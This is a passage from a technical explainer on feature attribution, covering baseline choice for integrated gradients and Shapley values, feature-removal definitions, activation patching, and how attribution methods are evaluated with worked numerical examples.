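The theory behind Shapley values assumes that any player can be removed from a group, as a builder can send a bricklayer home to see how the job goes without him. But a trained credit model that uses income cannot compute a score without a number for it. Anyone who wants to know what income contributed has to choose a number to represent its absence.

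Zero can be a bad choice to represent an absent input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A level of zero would be fatal, so setting the input to zero indicates extreme danger rather than a missing reading. If a patient's level really were zero, integrated gradients with a zero baseline would attribute none of the model's high risk estimate to blood sugar.

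### Why black pixels get no credit

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the neutral baseline for photographs. For text, where each word enters the network as a list of numbers, they suggest lists of zeros. A black image should not make the network score "fireboat" above any other label, so whatever score the photograph gets must come from what is in it.

A black baseline causes a problem because objects can also be black. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the pixel and the baseline are both black, this factor is zero, and the pixel gets no credit however much the network depends on it. Baseline Shapley, which sets absent features to their baseline values, also gives such pixels no credit, because replacing black with black never changes the output. When Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a photograph of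 a killer whale, the black parts of the whale received no credit.

A model with two pixels shows how much this can matter. Let x₁ be a pixel on the whale and x₂ a pixel in the background, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and let the score be

F = (1 − x₁)x₂

The score is high when a dark whale appears against a bright background. In the photograph, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so the score is 1.

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Credit for the whale | Credit for the background |
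|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Baseline Shapley gives the same shares as integrated gradients here. The black and white baselines give opposite answers, but both have a score of 0, so requiring a neutral prediction doesn't help us choose between them. Completeness doesn't help either, since the shares in each row add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score. The whale pixel passes the but-for test, because turning it white would lower the score to 0, but the shares computed with the black baseline don't show this.

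Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the inventors of integrated gradients knew about this property and regarded it as part of what a baseline is for. If black means that nothing is there, black pixels should get no credit. This is reasonable for a scan in which black marks the empty space around a patient's body, but not for a whale. Any other single colour would have the same problem, because objects of that colour would then get no credit.

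### Means, blurs and noise

A lender might use the average applicant as the baseline, so that the attributions show what distinguishes this applicant from a typical one, which is often what people want to know. However, if an applicant's income is exactly average, income would receive an attribution of zero, even if the model relied almost entirely on it. The average applicant may also be impossible. If six applicants in ten own a home, the average applicant has a home ownership value of 0.6, which the model never saw in training.

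We also have to decide whose average to use. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) compares a model's attributions for pairs of applicants who have similar finances but belong to different demographic groups. In its example, one applicant earns $60,000 and their group averages $50,000, while the other earns $62,000 and their group averages $55,000. Suppose the model gives every dollar the same weight. If we compare each applicant with their own group's average, their incomes get credit in proportion to $10,000 and $7,000, so the higher income seems to count for less. If we compare both with the first group's average, the amounts are $10,000 and $12,000, and the difference comes only from the $2,000 gap between their incomes.

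Popoola and Sheppard therefore require the same baseline for both members of a pair. They prove that the baseline then cancels out of the comparison if the model's gradients stay roughly constant along both routes. If the value the model gives an extra dollar depends on how much someone already earns, the comparison could still change if we used the second group's average for both. Separate averages can be useful for showing how each applicant stands within their own group, but they cannot show whether the model treats the two groups alike.

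For photographs, Sturmfels and colleagues consider several ways to avoid the blind spot of a single-colour baseline. One is to move every pixel as far from its actual value as the range of colours allows. Every pixel then differs from its baseline, but the baseline image, like a photographic negative, still contains much information about the original, so it hardly represents absence.

Blurring the image removes detail in a way people find natural, and it doesn't require choosing a colour. But a blurred pixel is an average of its neighbours, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes and gets little credit. This favours edges and fine textures. The middle of a large black patch on the whale would stay black when blurred, so it would again get almost no credit.

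Random noise favours no particular colour or edge. In any one random image, though, some pixels will happen to match the photograph, and these will get no credit, whether or not they are part of the whale. Averaging the attributions over many random images removes these accidents, but noise is still an unnatural input for a network trained only on photographs.

### Averaging over the data

Instead of noise, we can draw the baselines from the data on which the network was trained. Gabriel Erion and colleagues called this method expected gradients. It gives feature i the credit

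E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

where E means an average over baselines x′ drawn from the data and over values of α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The shares add up to the difference between the score for this photograph and the average score for the baselines. The justification is that if we did not know the value of a pixel, we would not assume it was black. We would expect it to be distributed as pixels in photographs usually are.

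Each baseline is now a realistic image, but the images the network receives between it and the input are not. The image halfway between a photograph of a whale and one of a bus, for example, looks something like a double exposure. The method also needs more computation, and Sturmfels and colleagues found that its shares took longer to add up to the right total than those of ordinary integrated gradients.

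Averaging over the data can still leave the blind spot. If a model adds up its features with fixed weights, expected gradients gives each feature a credit equal to its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, which is the same result as using the mean as the only baseline. For someone with an average income, comparisons with poorer and richer people give credits of opposite sign that cancel, so income gets no credit.

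### The 2020 comparison

Sturmfels and colleagues tested these baselines on Inception V4, an image network, using 1,000 photographs that it had classified correctly. For each baseline, they ranked the pixels by credit, replaced the highest-ranked ones with either average or blurred values, and recorded how quickly the score for the correct label fell. A faster fall suggests that the baseline picked out pixels that mattered more.

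Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test also replaced pixels with blurred ones. Another test replaced a whole box of pixels around the centre of the attributed credit. In that test, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random rankings, perhaps because the main object is usually near the middle of a photograph.

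These results do not identify a best baseline, because the test, like the methods it compares, has to replace the pixels it removes with something. The blurred baseline may have done well in the blurring test only because both use blurring. A score can also fall because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data, whether or not the replaced pixels were important.

Judging baselines by looking at the attributions is no safer. In one example from Sturmfels and colleagues, handwritten digits had a patch in the top left corner whose brightness indicated the correct answer, and a network trained on them relied heavily on the patch. A simple program that traced the edges of the digits produced more convincing pictures than expected gradients did, although it did not use the network. Sturmfels and colleagues did not recommend any baseline, and said that each one depends on an assumption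 about what it means for information to be missing.

### A baseline with the same output or a different one

Later proposals fit the baseline to each input. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, propose a baseline that differs from the input in every pixel but gives nearly the same network output. They argue that many image networks behave like a patchwork of linear functions, each with its own weights. A path from a distant baseline crosses several patches, so the attributions mix in weights that the network does not use near the input.

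Their baseline solves that problem by giving up much of a baseline's purpose. The network's output is nearly the same at the baseline as at the input, so by completeness the credits must add up to nearly zero. For example, suppose the output near the input is 4x₁ + x₂, the input is (2, 2), and the baseline is (1, 6). The output is 10 at both, and the credits are 4 and −4. Dividing each credit by the change in its feature correctly recovers the weights of 4 and 1. But someone who asks why the network scored the photograph so highly for "whale" wants to compare it with an image that the network would have scored lower.

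In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) look for an image of that kind. They alter the original photograph in small steps to bring the network's internal representation of it closer to that of another image with a different label. The final altered photograph is the baseline, and the steps form the path for the integration. The baseline therefore depends on both the photograph and the network. However, the search only has to bring the two representations closer together, so the final image may not look realistic to a person.

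### The healthy version of a scan

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that medical images need a realistic baseline. One of its data sets contains pressure recordings from the oesophagus. A healthy swallow produces a wave of pressure, and the absence of that wave can indicate a disorder. If low pressure has a value near zero, a baseline of zeros closely matches the recording where the wave is missing. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then close to zero, so the attribution gives little credit to the evidence a doctor most needs to see.

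They require a baseline to be a plausible medical image, close to the patient's own scan, in which the network finds little evidence of the disease. In other words, it should show what this patient's scan would have looked like without the disease.

They call the ideal case a perfect counterfactual baseline. Let S be a minimal set of features responsible for the prediction. A perfect counterfactual baseline has a neutral prediction, it is identical to the scan for every feature outside S, and the difference between the two predictions depends only on the features in S. They prove two propositions about it:

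1. Every feature outside S gets zero credit, and the credits within S add up to the whole difference in the prediction.
2. If b is any other baseline and CF\* is the perfect one, the attributions from b differ from the ideal attributions by at most C‖b − CF\*‖, where C = (L/2)‖x − CF\*‖ + G.

The double bars measure distance, L limits how fast the network's gradients can change between nearby inputs, and G is the largest gradient along the routes.

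The proof of the first proposition uses the same fact that causes trouble for black pixels. A healthy part of the scan equals its baseline, so (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. The result therefore holds for any baseline that changes only the features in some set, whether or not that set contains the disease. The proposition assumes that the baseline changes the right features, but finding such a baseline is the hard part.

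The second proposition limits only the worst possible error. A baseline closer to the perfect one has a lower limit, but its actual error could still be larger. The proof also assumes that gradients change smoothly, so it does not cover networks with kinks, where the gradient jumps. Geiger and colleagues tested this more directly by making artificial data for which they knew the perfect baseline. As they moved the baseline away from it, the attributions gradually became worse.

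They generated healthy versions of real scans with an autoencoder and a diffusion model. The autoencoder compressed each scan into a short code, adjusted the code until the classifier's output moved towards "healthy", and turned the code back into an image. The diffusion model added noise to each scan, then removed it while steering the result towards a healthy image. The table shows the percentage of credit that fell outside the regions marked as diseased, so lower is better.

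| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| Blurred scan | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Uniform noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| Many training scans (expected gradients) | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| Mean of the healthy scans | 81 | 91 | 83 |
| Zhuo and Ge's method | 88 | 96 | 91 |
| Healthy version (autoencoder) | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 75 | 85 | 60 |

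The generated baselines did best overall, although a simple blur was slightly better than the autoencoder on chest X-rays. Compared with a baseline of zeros, the best baseline for each data set reduced the credit placed outside the marked regions by about 15 per cent for the pressure recordings and 8 per cent for the other two, but between 60 and 85 per cent of the credit still lay outside. Showing the doctor only the difference between the scan and its healthy version was worse, with 87 to 97 per cent outside. The generators also change parts of the image unrelated to the disease, and integrated gradients gives little weight to changes that hardly affect the network.

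These percentages measure how well the attributions agree with the people who marked the scans, which can differ from what the network uses. Suppose a network for chest X-rays relies partly on a hospital's stamp in the corner, because that hospital treated most of the sick patients in the training data. If the generator removes the disease but leaves the stamp, the stamp gets no credit. The map looks cleaner and scores better, but the doctor doesn't find out that the network relies on the stamp. The definition of a perfect baseline would rule this case out if the stamp kept the prediction from being neutral, but a practical generator isn't guaranteed to meet that definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a map can match human annotations perfectly while misrepresenting the model.

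Geiger and colleagues found a sign that this could be happening. They took the attributions from the baseline of zeros and deleted all the credit outside the marked regions. If the network relied on those regions, replacing pixels in order of the remaining credit should have lowered its score quickly, but it did not on any of the three data sets. They could not tell whether the network was using information from elsewhere or whether the replacement pixels were distorting its output. A hospital that wants to check for shortcuts should therefore also use a baseline that changes the whole scan.

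### Neutral outputs and full disclosure

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the absence of information as a network output that gives every label the same probability. Starting from the original image, the method changes the image in small steps so that the predictions move towards this uniform output by the shortest route, and it adds up the gradients along the way. Users therefore don't have to choose a black, grey or noise image as the reference.

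The method still needs an image at the end of the route, and the shares add up to the difference in score between the photograph and that image. The method finds the final image by a search that depends on several settings, and the image may not quite reach an even prediction. An even prediction is also an odd way to represent ignorance about a rare disease. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a doctor who knows nothing about a patient should estimate a risk of 1 per cent, not 50. Martino and Tschiatschek allow for other references, including a tie between two chosen labels, which would suit someone asking why the network chose "whale" rather than "dolphin". In tests on six image networks, their method clearly beat its rivals on one measure of quality and roughly matched them on others.

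Sarpong and Commey surveyed 105 works and conclude that every attribution method of this kind depends on choices its users rarely see, including the baseline, the route from it, and what it means for a feature to be absent. They offer a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, on the principle that a picture or ranking should come with its assumptions. They also argue that when two methods disagree about a prediction, the disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices.

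Readers who don't know that the baseline was black may conclude from the whale example that the network does not use the whale's pixels. With that baseline, a black whale could not have received any credit. Even when the baseline is a poor choice, reporting it lets other people check whether a different one would reverse the result.

### Should the other features change too?

Features are often correlated, so we have to decide whether the value we give an absent feature should depend on the features that are still present. For example, if we remove a four-year-old's height but keep their age, we could draw a height from the whole population or only from four-year-olds.

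Suppose S is the group of features that are present. Three definitions of v(S), the output when only S is present, are in common use:

- **Interventional removal.** Keep the actual values of the features in S, draw the others from the data without regard to S, and average the model's output.
- **Conditional removal.** Average the model's output over cases in the data that have the same values for the features in S.
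- **Causal-graph removal.** Set the features in S to their actual values, let these changes affect any features that S causes, and average the output.

Baseline Shapley is a special case of interventional removal in which the absent features always take their values from one fixed input. Sarpong and Commey note that interventional and conditional removal agree in general only if the features are independent.

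The two definitions can give different results even for a simple model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, so that f = x₁. Suppose that in the data x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. We want to explain the output of 1 at the input (1, 1). The average output is 0.5 with no features present and 1 with both present. With only x₁ present, the output is also 1 under either definition.

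The definitions differ only when x₂ is present alone. Under interventional removal, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v is 0.5. Under conditional removal, knowing that x₂ is 1 tells us that x₁ is 1 too, so v is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives these Shapley values:

| Removal | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 | ½(0 + 0) = 0 |
| Conditional | ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25 | ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25 |

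Conditional removal gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses.

### The case for intervention

Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 that this is a mistake about causation. They distinguished the facts about a person from the numbers entered into the model. A child's age affects her height, but entering a different age does not change the height already entered. The model's output depends only on these entries. To find the effect of one entry, we should therefore set it and let the others vary as they usually do, which is what interventional removal does.

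On this view, using conditional removal confuses setting a value with observing it, as in the case of the mock papers. Seeing that x₂ is 1 is good evidence that the output will be 1, but changing x₂ or deleting it from the model would not change the output, as x₂'s interventional share of zero suggests.

### The case for realistic inputs

Christopher Frye and colleagues objected to this way of removing features in 2021. Calculating the interventional share of x₂ requires running the model on the input (0, 1), which never occurs. A trained model's output for such an input may be arbitrary, since training did not constrain its output there.

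A second model, g = 101x₁ − 100x₂, returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), just as f does, so the two models agree on every real case. At (1, 1), the interventional shares for g are 50.5 and −50, but the conditional shares are still 0.25 and 0.25. Someone who wants to understand how the model treats real people may reasonably find such large interventional shares misleading.

Frye and colleagues also warned that interventional removal can conceal a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. Suppose x₂ records a person's sex, and x₁ is another fact that reveals it perfectly. The model f gives the two sexes completely different outcomes, but the interventional share for sex is zero. In work from 2020 that Popoola and Sheppard cite, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that someone can also deliberately hide discrimination, by building a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial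 inputs that an explanation method uses.

Janzing's supporters can answer that the model f does not use the entry for sex, and that the attribution correctly points to x₁, the feature the lender would have to remove. Conditional removal would not help the lender decide which feature to remove, because it gives the same shares to f, to g and to a model that uses only x₂. It also requires an estimate of how the features vary together for every possible group S. A poor estimate may introduce errors into the attributions that a reader could not easily notice.

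Janzing and colleagues seem right about what the model does with its inputs, which is what an engineer who intends to change the model needs to know. An auditor who wants to know whether outcomes differ between men and women needs a conditional comparison, though comparing the outcomes directly would be simpler than computing a Shapley value. When two features never vary separately in the data, it is often better not to divide the credit between them. If we treat x₁ and x₂ as one feature, it gets 0.5 under both definitions for both f and g, and we don't have to run the model on an impossible input.

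### Following the causal graph

In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) find both definitions unsatisfactory for questions about the world. In their example, a model predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority, and education helps people become senior. Interventional removal ignores this effect because it keeps the employee's education but draws seniority from everyone. Conditional removal accounts for the effect, but it also treats education as evidence about age, even though getting a degree doesn't change a person's age.

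Do-Shapley values, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced, use causal-graph removal:

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)]

Here "do" marks an intervention in Pearl's sense, Y is the outcome, and s stands for the actual values of the features in S. Setting education affects seniority but not age.

In the coaching example, each day of coaching adds one mark directly and half a mock paper, and each paper adds two marks. A model that captured these effects would predict 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 marks for the student with four days of coaching and three papers. Suppose we compare her with students who had no coaching and whose papers and marks average zero.

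| What we set | Interventional | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Coaching only | 4 | 8 |
| Papers only | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Share of coaching | 4 | 6 |
| Share of papers | 6 | 4 |

The papers rank first under interventional removal, but coaching ranks first under causal-graph removal. The do-Shapley value of coaching is six marks, the average of its two earlier effects of eight and four, because coaching comes before the papers in one order and after them in the other. The parent deciding whether to pay for coaching still needs the eight-mark effect.

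The student actually gained 11 marks, so one is left over. Parafita and colleagues prove that we can assign this mark to the other influences on the outcome, written as V in the earlier equations, if those influences simply add to the outcome and no hidden factor affects both the outcome and the features.

Two related methods need less causal information. Causal Shapley values also account for the effects of interventions, but require only a rough causal ordering of the features. Asymmetric Shapley values keep conditional removal and use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the example where f = x₁, suppose that x₂ causes x₁. Asymmetric Shapley values then add x₂ first, giving x₂ the full 0.5 and x₁ nothing, even though the model uses only x₁. Do-Shapley values give each feature 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂ instead, both asymmetric and do-Shapley values give x₁ the full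 0.5.

Reversing one arrow in a causal graph can therefore change the shares completely, and the data in this example fit either direction equally well. Parafita and colleagues assume that the user knows the graph and acknowledge that their results are sensitive to mistakes in it. They must also be able to work out the effect of every intervention from the available data, which hidden common causes can prevent.

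Parafita and colleagues make the calculation practical. With the original method, users might have to derive and estimate a separate formula for every group of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model that can simulate all the interventions. In tests on artificial data, models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values. They also save time by skipping features that can't change the result. For example, if A affects the outcome only through B, setting both gives the same result as setting B alone. For a model with 100 variables and 1,000 sampled orders, skipping these features and storing repeated results reduced the running time from 26 minutes to 21.

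### Replacing activations inside a network

Researchers who switch off part of a network must also choose a value to replace its output, because later parts of the network still need that input. Common replacements are zero, the average activation over many texts, and an activation resampled from another text.

Zero often has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every text, and later neurons have adjusted to this during training. Setting it to 0 could ruin the output, which would make the neuron look important, although it carries no information about the text. Replacing it with its average of 5 changes nothing. Even an engineer who wants to delete the neuron to save computation may prefer the average, because they can usually build the constant 5 into the next layer's settings and remove the neuron without loss.

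The average can also be a value that never occurs. For example, one neuron might be +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and a second neuron might compute its absolute value, which is always 1. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the first neuron's average is 0. Replacing its activation with that average changes the second neuron's value to 0, which no actual input produces. Resampling avoids this because it only supplies +1 or −1.

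Resampling has a problem that we saw with f and g. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activation, and a later neuron responds only when they differ. If we resample only one of the two, their activations will often differ, and the later neuron will respond to a difference that we created. Taking both activations from the same text keeps them consistent, but then we learn only about the two neurons together.

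The texts we resample from determine what we compare the neuron's activation with. Activation patching usually takes the replacement from one chosen text. For example, it might replace the neuron's activation on "The manager" with its activation on "The managers". These texts differ only in number, so the test shows what the neuron contributes by distinguishing singular from plural. If we took the activation from an arbitrary text, we would also replace any information the neuron carries about the topic or the word's position, and a large effect could come from number, topic or position.

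Unlike someone explaining a salary, researchers know the causal graph, because the network's equations specify how each activation depends on earlier ones.

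## What attributions say about a model's counterfactual behaviour

Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that her income took 12 points off her credit score and her debts took off 3. These numbers don't imply that earning more would help her, or that it would help more than paying off debt, though she will probably conclude both. This is true even if the lender chose a sensible baseline and calculated the attributions correctly.

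### One attribution, many slopes

Suppose two models each have a single feature x. One returns x and the other returns 3x − 2x². Both return 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both models, because the only feature must account for the whole rise. But if we raise x from 1 to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.88.

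Both models have the form x + cx(1 − x), with c = 0 for the first and c = 2 for the second. The second term is zero at both the baseline and the input, so c does not affect the attribution. The slope at the input is 1 − c, which can be any number.

| c | Attribution | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
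| 2 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 |

The attribution is the same in all four models, but someone who wants a higher output should raise x in the first two and lower it in the last. In the third, a small change in either direction slightly lowers the output.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that the same thing can happen with any number of features and any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Suppose we use attributions to decide whether a model's output rises or falls when we raise a feature slightly. Our test's sensitivity is the probability that it reports a rise when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it reports a fall when there is one, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. The theorem states that

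sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Random guessing would do just as well. If we ignored the model and reported a rise 70 per cent of the time, our sensitivity would be 0.7 and our specificity 0.3.

The theorem holds under two conditions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that we can change a model's behaviour far from the input without changing it nearby. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not. Second, the question must concern a region around the input that excludes the baseline, or excludes part of it if the baseline is a distribution.

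Additive models, F = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), show how the proof works. For these models, SHAP and integrated gradients with a single baseline both attribute fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ) to feature j. Suppose one model's output rises near the input and another's falls. We can change the second model's functions near the baseline so that every feature has the same attribution as in the first, without changing its behaviour near the input. A test that uses only attributions then reports a rise with the same probability p for both models, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

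A positive attribution therefore does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a large one does not show that the model is especially sensitive to the feature. The model may still respond to changes in a feature whose attribution is zero. These limits matter to an auditor checking whether a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray, and to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

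The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions mislead people about networks trained in practice. Training might favour simple functions whose slopes near the input resemble their average slopes from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight data sets and found that repeatedly running the model on changed inputs could outperform many more complex attribution methods.

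The theorem limits what anyone can infer from attribution methods that meet both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proving that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions at once, but SHAP and integrated gradients meet both completeness and linearity.

### Comparing with the baseline or asking about a change

A defender of these methods can reply that 1 is the right attribution for both x and 3x − 2x², because it accounts for the difference between the outputs at the baseline and the input and is not defined as a forecast of the output at 1.1. We would not expect to learn from "driving at 80 rather than 50 caused the collision" whether driving at 79 would have avoided it. Sarpong and Commey likewise distinguish an attribution from the effect of changing a feature.

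This reply is correct about the definition, but anyone who gives it concedes that attributions don't show the applicant what would happen if she earned more. She can infer from completeness only that she would get the baseline's score if she matched the baseline in every feature. If the features interact, the attribution to her income may not equal the effect of changing only her income to the baseline value.

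Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to define the task and then query the model directly. The lender can enter an income £2,000 higher, keep everything else the same, and read off the new score. If the question covers many possible changes, we can test a random sample. For example, testing 400 random small changes to a photograph is enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of such changes would alter the label.

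Direct queries test only the changes that someone thinks to try, so an engineer with 10,000 features may still find attributions useful for choosing which ones to test first. The lender's query changes only the income entry, but if the applicant took a better-paid job, her length of employment would also go back to zero. A forecast of her score would need to change both entries.

### Deleting the highest-scoring features

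Researchers often test attribution methods by deletion, the test Sturmfels and colleagues used on baselines. They replace the highest-ranked pixels and measure how fast the score falls. In the reverse test, insertion, they start from an image made entirely of baseline values and restore the highest-ranked pixels first. Deletion is a but-for test applied to growing groups of pixels, so it checks a counterfactual, but only for the kind of replacement used.

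*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with the image network ResNet50. The methods' ranking under deletion depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels, such as zeros, noise or a local average.

The same problem arises in a linear model. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 8). Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and 8 for x₂, so the test favours a method that ranks x₂ first. If we instead shift each feature by the same small amount, the output changes three times as much for x₁, which favours a method that ranks x₁ first. Picard and colleagues show more generally that, for linear models, integrated gradients is among the best methods when the test sets deleted features to zero, while methods that use the gradient alone do best when the test adds noise.

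As in the comparison of baselines, a score can also change because the altered image is unlike the network's training images. Insertion ranked methods more consistently than deletion across 11 baselines, but Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the methods' insertion score came while the images were still very unlike the training images. They think the test mainly gives high scores to whichever method makes the image look normal soonest. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training images, so deletion's unstable rankings may be more trustworthy.

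None of the tested replacements both removed information well and kept the images familiar. With most of them, the network still classified the image as an object with high confidence after every pixel had been replaced, so the image meant to represent absence was evidence for something else.

### Retraining after deletion

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. Researchers delete the highest-scoring features from every image in the data set, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with features missing, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. By this test, many popular attribution methods did no better than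 choosing pixels at random.

That result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because ROAR tests a different network from the one the attributions describe. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. An attribution that gives the first pixel all the credit is right. If we delete that pixel and retrain, the new network can use the second and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would count the attribution as a failure. The second pixel is a backup, like Billy's rock, but the network can use it only after retraining.

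Cai and colleagues identify a further problem with negative attributions. Suppose that, from the stripes alone, a network scores a photograph of a zebra 2 for "zebra" and 0 for "horse". The body's shape adds 1 to the "zebra" score and 3 to the "horse" score. The network converts scores into probabilities by comparing their exponentials, so the shape lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.88 to 0.5 and gets a negative attribution. ROAR deletes the features with the highest attributions first, which removes the stripes and leaves the body. A retrained network can then learn to recognise zebras by their shape.

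Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-scoring features and deleting the rest before retraining. If the attributions are good, the retrained network should still be accurate. In their illustration with integrated gradients, both tests deleted 90 per cent of the features, and accuracy was more than 20 per cent higher with this version than with ROAR. When they instead deleted the features with the largest scores regardless of sign, accuracy was 6 per cent lower than with random deletion. The attributions had identified relevant features, but ROAR did not show this because it left features with negative scores in place.

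Deleting part of an image can also add information. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a later test, ROAD, which showed that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the label. If someone cuts a zebra out of a photograph, a retrained network can still recognise it from the shape of the hole. ROAD fills the deleted regions with estimated values instead of retraining the network.

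These tests can show that a method found information relevant to the task. To learn what the original network would do after a particular change, we have to make that change and run that network.

### Testing against a known answer

Some researchers avoid these problems by building a model whose correct attribution they can calculate. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025), Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly used logical formulae such as "A and (B or C)". They generated ten random formulae for each number of variables from three to ten and trained a network to compute each one with perfect accuracy. Each network had 12 inputs, some of them irrelevant, and the researchers tested every combination of true and false.

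They used each variable's degree of responsibility, the 1/(k + 1) score from the committee vote, as the correct answer. An earlier benchmark had counted a variable as relevant only if changing it alone would change the output, so it counted neither part of "true or true" as relevant. The but-for test makes the same mistake when two rocks land together.

They compared each method's attributions with the correct ones using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The table shows the results for formulae with ten variables. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

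| Method | Only AND and OR | NOT and XOR allowed too |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Gradient alone | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| Gradient times input | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX, the researchers' own tool, estimates degrees of responsibility, so the comparison favours it. Shapley values measure something different, so even exact ones would not match the standard. In the earlier example of a leak and two matches, the degrees of responsibility are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when scaled to sum to 1. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. B-ReX did not do best on every test. On one fixed formula that joins two XORs with an AND, it identified exactly the relevant variables 64 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the gradient alone.

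XOR shows the danger of reading attributions as forecasts. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0), so the output is 0 for both the actual input and the baseline. Starting from the baseline, changing either input to 1 raises the output to 1, and then changing the other lowers it to 0. Each input therefore gets +1 in one order and −1 in the other, and both Shapley values are 0. Yet changing either actual input alone would change the output. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues blame the poor results for Shapley values on sampling and on an assumption that features contribute additively. The choice of baseline may matter as much, because responsibility depends on changes away from the actual input, while a Shapley value also averages over steps that begin far from it.

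More recent benchmarks use numerical outcomes. *CAS* (2026) defines an outcome by an equation with three interventions, each of which is either present or absent, and six characteristics of the person who receives them. It runs all eight combinations of interventions to find the exact causal Shapley values, then checks how well a model trained on data recovers them. For a person with average characteristics who receives all three interventions, the equation in its main interaction scenario gives these results:

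| Intervention | Effect by itself | Shapley value | Lost if we remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.450 | 1.90 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.175 | −0.20 |

The third intervention has a positive Shapley value, but removing it would raise the outcome by 0.20, because it interferes with the second. This happens even though the Shapley values are exact, the causal model is correct, and the baseline is the absence of all three interventions. A doctor deciding whether to stop the third intervention should therefore use the last column.

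*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tests attribution methods against exact causal effects in an artificial data set. It compares only how the features are ranked, because effects, unlike attributions, do not have to add up to a total. Its own method, which follows a causal graph, did best. As with B-ReX, the researchers tested the method on the target they had built it for, so a good score shows that it reaches that target, not that everyone should want that target.

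### Features inside a language model

Researchers can intervene on a real language model and measure what happens, even though nobody knows the correct attributions. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, intervened on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP and integrated gradients to explain the probe, then altered each feature inside GPT-2 Small and recorded the change in the gap between the model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful".

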